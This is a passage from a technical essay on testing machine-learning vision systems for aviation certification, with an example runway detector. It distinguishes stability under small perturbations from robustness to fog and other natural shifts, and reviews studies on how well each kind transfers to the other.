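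Letting the component abstain keeps those images in the test. Suppose the model gives each image a score from 0 to 1, and the component reports "runway" above 0.6, "no runway" below 0.4 and "uncertain" in between. If disturbances smaller than δ move the score by at most 0.15, they can't turn "runway" into "no runway", but they can still turn it into "uncertain", which reduces availability.

Accuracy figures alone don't show how a disturbance changes the result for each image. *What Paired Evaluations Reveal under Visual Perturbations* (Wei, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with two images of the same class and a system that accepts an answer only if the model's confidence is at least 0.8. On the clean images, the model gives the correct label confidences of 0.9 and 0.6, so the system accepts one correct answer. After a disturbance, the confidences are 0.6 and 0.2. There are only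 two labels, so 0.2 for the correct one means 0.8 for the wrong one, and the system accepts one wrong answer. If the image that started at 0.9 fell to 0.6, the system only stopped accepting a correct answer for it. If it fell to 0.2, an accepted correct answer became an accepted error, which is much more serious. The totals are the same in both cases, so testers have to record which outputs belong to the same image.

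### What 204 classifiers showed in 2020

*Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (Taori, Dave and colleagues, 2020) is the classic study of whether models that resist small or artificial changes also do better in new places or with new cameras. It tested 204 classifiers under 213 conditions, all based on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. Some conditions were synthetic, such as added noise, simulated fog and adversarial perturbations. Seven natural test sets contained only unmodified images, such as frames from videos and a newly collected version of the ImageNet test set.

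Their main methodological point is that accuracy confuses such comparisons. A model that falls from 80% to 75% on new images seems to cope better with change than one that falls from 90% to 76%, although the second is still slightly more accurate. They therefore used 78 ordinary models to calculate β, the accuracy one would expect on the new images given the accuracy on the old ones, and defined effective robustness as the excess over it:

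$$\rho(f) = \mathrm{acc}_2(f) - \beta(\mathrm{acc}_1(f)).$$

Here acc₁ is the accuracy on the standard test set and acc₂ the accuracy on the changed one.

Effective robustness to synthetic corruptions had a correlation of only 0.24 with effective robustness on the newly collected photographs, and so accounted for about 6% of the variation between models. For adversarial perturbations, the correlation was −0.05. These figures may understate the connection, because even the best of the highly accurate models beat the expected score by only about two percentage points, which left little variation to predict.

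Agnihotri and colleagues found a correlation of 0.759 between raw scores on synthetic corruptions and raw scores in real bad weather. Raw scores include the effect of general accuracy, which Taori's group removed, so the two results don't necessarily conflict. Ordinary accuracy already predicted most of what a synthetic test could predict about performance on the new photographs.

The video results come closest to EASA's idea of stability. The score for each video was the model's worst answer among about 20 neighbouring frames, which look almost identical to a person. Models trained on adversarial perturbations did 6.7 percentage points better than expected on one video set and 4.9 on the other, so their resistance to artificial changes carried over to small natural ones. On those worst frames, they were still an average of 8.5 and 0.7 points less accurate than comparable ordinary models,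 because they were less accurate to begin with. An applicant who reported only the drop in score would therefore make the less accurate model look better.

Adversarial training did help with one large natural change. One adversarially trained model beat its ordinary counterpart by 5.7 points on a set of drawings, sculptures and other renditions of familiar objects. Adversarial robustness therefore sometimes transferred to natural changes, but not reliably.

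### What changes with large pretrained models?

Developers now often start from a model that someone else trained on hundreds of millions of images from the web. CLIP, which OpenAI trained on images and their captions, is the best-known example. *Robustness May be More Brittle than We Think* (2023) notes that CLIP is much more accurate on changed versions of ImageNet than models that match its accuracy on the original but were trained on far less data.

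Such models may have learned to cope with unfamiliar images, or they may have seen similar images in training. Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) favour the second explanation in *LAION-C*. They searched LAION, a web collection used to train many such models, and easily found pictures with the noise, blur and weather effects of the standard corruption benchmark. They then created six deliberately strange distortions, such as rebuilding a photograph as a mosaic of other photographs, and tested 58 models. Scores on the old benchmark had levelled off, while scores on the new distortions were much lower on average and varied widely. Still, the best models matched or beat the best of 19 human volunteers on the new distortions, so large models do have some ability to handle unfamiliar images.

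Aircraft cameras don't produce mosaics of other photographs, so these scores don't predict performance in fog, but they do affect how an applicant can use older tests. If the training data contained simulated fog, a good result in simulated fog is evidence about a familiar condition and shouldn't count as an out-of-distribution case under LM-13. An applicant who builds on a purchased model may not be able to find out what its training data contained.

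Other recent results also suggest caution. *An Analysis of Model Robustness across Concurrent Distribution Shifts* (2025) found that large pretrained models did well on data sets with controlled changes but often helped little on real-world ones. In *What Does Attention Transfer Transfer?* (2026), which compares ways of training one type of vision network, the methods ranked differently under natural changes than under synthetic corruptions. That comparison includes only one training run for each of two methods, so it is weak evidence alone, but it agrees with the findings from 2020.

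Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness of Vision Foundation Models to Common Perturbations*, tested six models from OpenAI and Meta with nine kinds of everyday edits, such as JPEG compression and brightness changes, and called the models generally non-robust. *Response Wide Shut?* (2025) describes models that combine images and text as fairly robust to many common corruptions. These findings appear to conflict, but the two studies measured different things. Liu's group measured how far an edit moves the list of numbers with which a model represents an image, which requires no correct answer, while *Response Wide Shut?* concerns performance on a task. The numbers can move a long way without changing the answer, so a model can do badly on a stability test and well on an accuracy test with the same edited image. The two properties are still related, since Liu and colleagues also report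 that their measures can predict how much performance on later tasks will suffer.

### How far does the connection reach?

Geometry explains why resistance to worst-case changes carries over to some disturbances and not to others. Suppose the nearest image that changes the detector's "runway" label is 31 grey levels away, measured as the square root of the summed squared pixel changes. Camera noise with a standard deviation of 0.5 levels on each of a million pixels has a total length of about 500, far more than 31. But the noise points in a random direction, and if the boundary between labels is nearly flat, only the part of the noise that points towards it matters. That part has a standard deviation of 0.5, so the boundary is 62 standard deviations away and noise will practically never reach it.

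Fog is different because it changes all the pixels in a coordinated way. If it moves a typical pixel by 40 levels, the total length of the change is 40,000, and nothing ensures that the change points away from the boundary. *Optimism in the Face of Adversity* (2020) draws the same distinction. Resistance to worst-case changes provably improves resistance to random noise, but it is little evidence of resistance to natural changes that the chosen distance doesn't represent.

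Wei and colleagues provide the most useful measurement of the limits of this connection. They tested 44 classifiers on copies of photographs altered with nine synthetic corruptions at two strengths. They then tested the same classifiers on physical recaptures, which are new camera shots of the same photographs on a screen or in print. For each photograph that a classifier originally labelled correctly, they averaged the classifier's confidence in the correct label over the corrupted copies and treated a low average as a sign of risk.

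| Way of choosing 20% of the images for recapture | Failures found, mild screen conditions | Failures found, mild print conditions |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 20% | 20% |
| Lowest confidence on the clean image | 58% | 36% |
| Lowest average confidence on the corrupted copies | 67% | 45% |

When the researchers gave each image the score of another image of the same class, most of the predictive power disappeared. The predictive power therefore comes mostly from how the model responds to the particular image, not just from some classes being harder than others. Under the most extreme print conditions, however, the ranking was hardly better than chance (AUROC 0.512). The researchers first explored the method on the same images they used to evaluate it, which could have inflated the results, but the advantage under mild conditions remained when they swapped the two halves of the data.

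For the runway detector, this suggests using stability tests to decide which scenes to record in real haze first. If testers can record only a fifth of the scenes, they should choose those where the reported offset changes most under synthetic disturbances. They can't use the stability results as a reason to skip the recordings, and the ranking may be worthless for dense fog.

### When training for one property harms another

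Adversarial training can lower accuracy on ordinary images, as the 2020 video results show. *Adversarial and Natural Perturbations for General Robustness* (2020) found that it also lowered performance on natural perturbations. Training on natural perturbations, however, also made the models more resistant to adversarial ones. The paper notes that this contradicts earlier work by Laugros and colleagues, so the direction of transfer probably depends on the perturbations and data involved.

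More recent models show a similar pattern. *Beyond Standard Benchmarks* (Jia, MaungMaung and colleagues, 2026) tested 22 models that combine vision and language, including six versions of CLIP that developers had fine-tuned to resist adversarial perturbations. These versions did worse than plain CLIP on unmodified photographs chosen for their difficulty (34% correct) and on photographs of objects carrying misleading written labels (32% correct). Their accuracy on ordinary ImageNet photographs was comparable to plain CLIP's, but across several tasks such versions often lost performance on standard benchmarks. The groups of models differ in size and design, so fine-tuning may not explain the whole gap. SigLIP2, a newer family with a different training method and different data, did best overall.

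A likely reason is that, as in the earlier example of runway and grass, adversarial training makes a model rely on features that a small change can't hide, whether or not they are the right ones. *Explicit Tradeoffs between Adversarial and Natural Distributional Robustness* (2022) argues that adversarial training affects how much a model relies on spurious features, which go with the correct answer in the training data but don't cause it. Suppose most runways in the detector's training images have a large terminal building beside them. A change of 3 grey levels can hide faint texture in the asphalt but not a terminal, so adversarial training might make the detector rely more on terminals. That would improve its stability but make it worse at small airfields without a terminal.

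Liu and colleagues, however, report that their fine-tuning made models more robust to everyday edits without making them less useful. Resisting specific, realistic edits is easier than resisting every possible change below δ, because the model has to give up fewer useful features. Training for adverse conditions can also reduce performance in normal ones, as when the drone detector trained on foggy images did worse in clear air. After training for either stability or robustness, developers need to repeat the tests for the other and for ordinary accuracy.

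### Should standards keep the two apart?

The evidence on transfer is a good reason for separate tests, since neither test can replace the other. The causes of failure also differ between models. In *Unlocking the Potential of Vision Foundation Models for Multi-Task Dense Prediction* (2026), the strongest noise cut a model's score for labelling every pixel from 84.48 on clean images to 47.50, while the strongest loss of contrast cut it only to 81.95. The drone detector lost nearly all its performance in synthetic fog.

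Separate tests also allow different pass criteria and methods. For noise, the criterion can be that the output changes only slightly, which a tool can sometimes prove. For fog, it can be that the model's output has an acceptable offset or that there is a warning, which testers usually have to check using examples.

Some specialists nevertheless use a single category. Vidot and colleagues group noise, corner cases and sensor malfunctions together as abnormal inputs. Agogino and colleagues propose calling a model robust if it maintains its intended behaviour under bounded perturbation or variation of its input. This definition is simpler, but developers would still need two criteria to apply it, because they would have to specify that the detector should keep its answer in noise and withhold it in dense fog.

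Another objection is that edge cases appear on both of EASA's lists. This is mostly a problem of presentation, since testers can use the same hazy image in a separate test for each objective.

The objection that noise and fog lie on a continuum is harder to answer. Very thin fog is a small perturbation, and there is no natural point at which thickening fog becomes an adverse condition. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) gives some support for treating severity as a scale. It reports that road-sign classifiers trained on modelled snow or haze also did comparatively well when the weather effects were more severe than in training.

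A calculation for the runway detector shows where δ would cut this scale. Suppose asphalt 500 m away measures 80 grey levels in clear air and the fog itself measures 220. With fog of density β, the asphalt brightens by

$$(220 - 80)\,(1 - e^{-500\beta}).$$

This stays below a δ of 3 levels only while β is less than about 0.00004 per metre, which corresponds to a visibility of roughly 70 km. The stability claim therefore stops applying in air that a pilot would still call perfectly clear. If the applicant's first test in adverse conditions is at a visibility of 1,000 m, neither objective covers visibilities between 1,000 m and roughly 70 km, and the drone detector lost most of its performance in light to moderate fog. A boundary on a continuum is acceptable only if there is no gap on either side of it. Applicants should therefore test at fog densities that increase in steps from zero to the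 limit of the domain.

The division also lets applicants classify a failure under the less demanding objective. Any change beyond δ, such as the insect smear on the lens, falls under LM-13, where EASA doesn't demand complete coverage. If a slightly longer exposure makes the reported offset jump by 0.80 m, the applicant might therefore present the jump as an isolated adverse case. This needn't be dishonest, since the MLEAP team itself classified its gamma-ray results in two ways. A simple safeguard would be to keep one list of failures and count each under both objectives until the applicant shows that one doesn't apply.

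Durand and colleagues propose a single weighted probability of failure, which would count every failure without anyone having to decide its category. A safety assessment ultimately needs this probability, but it is only as reliable as its least reliable input. If the noise results come from thousands of real frames and the fog results from a simulator that overstates the detector's performance, the combined figure doesn't show which results to doubt. Regulators could ask for the overall probability and still require the two sets of results behind it.
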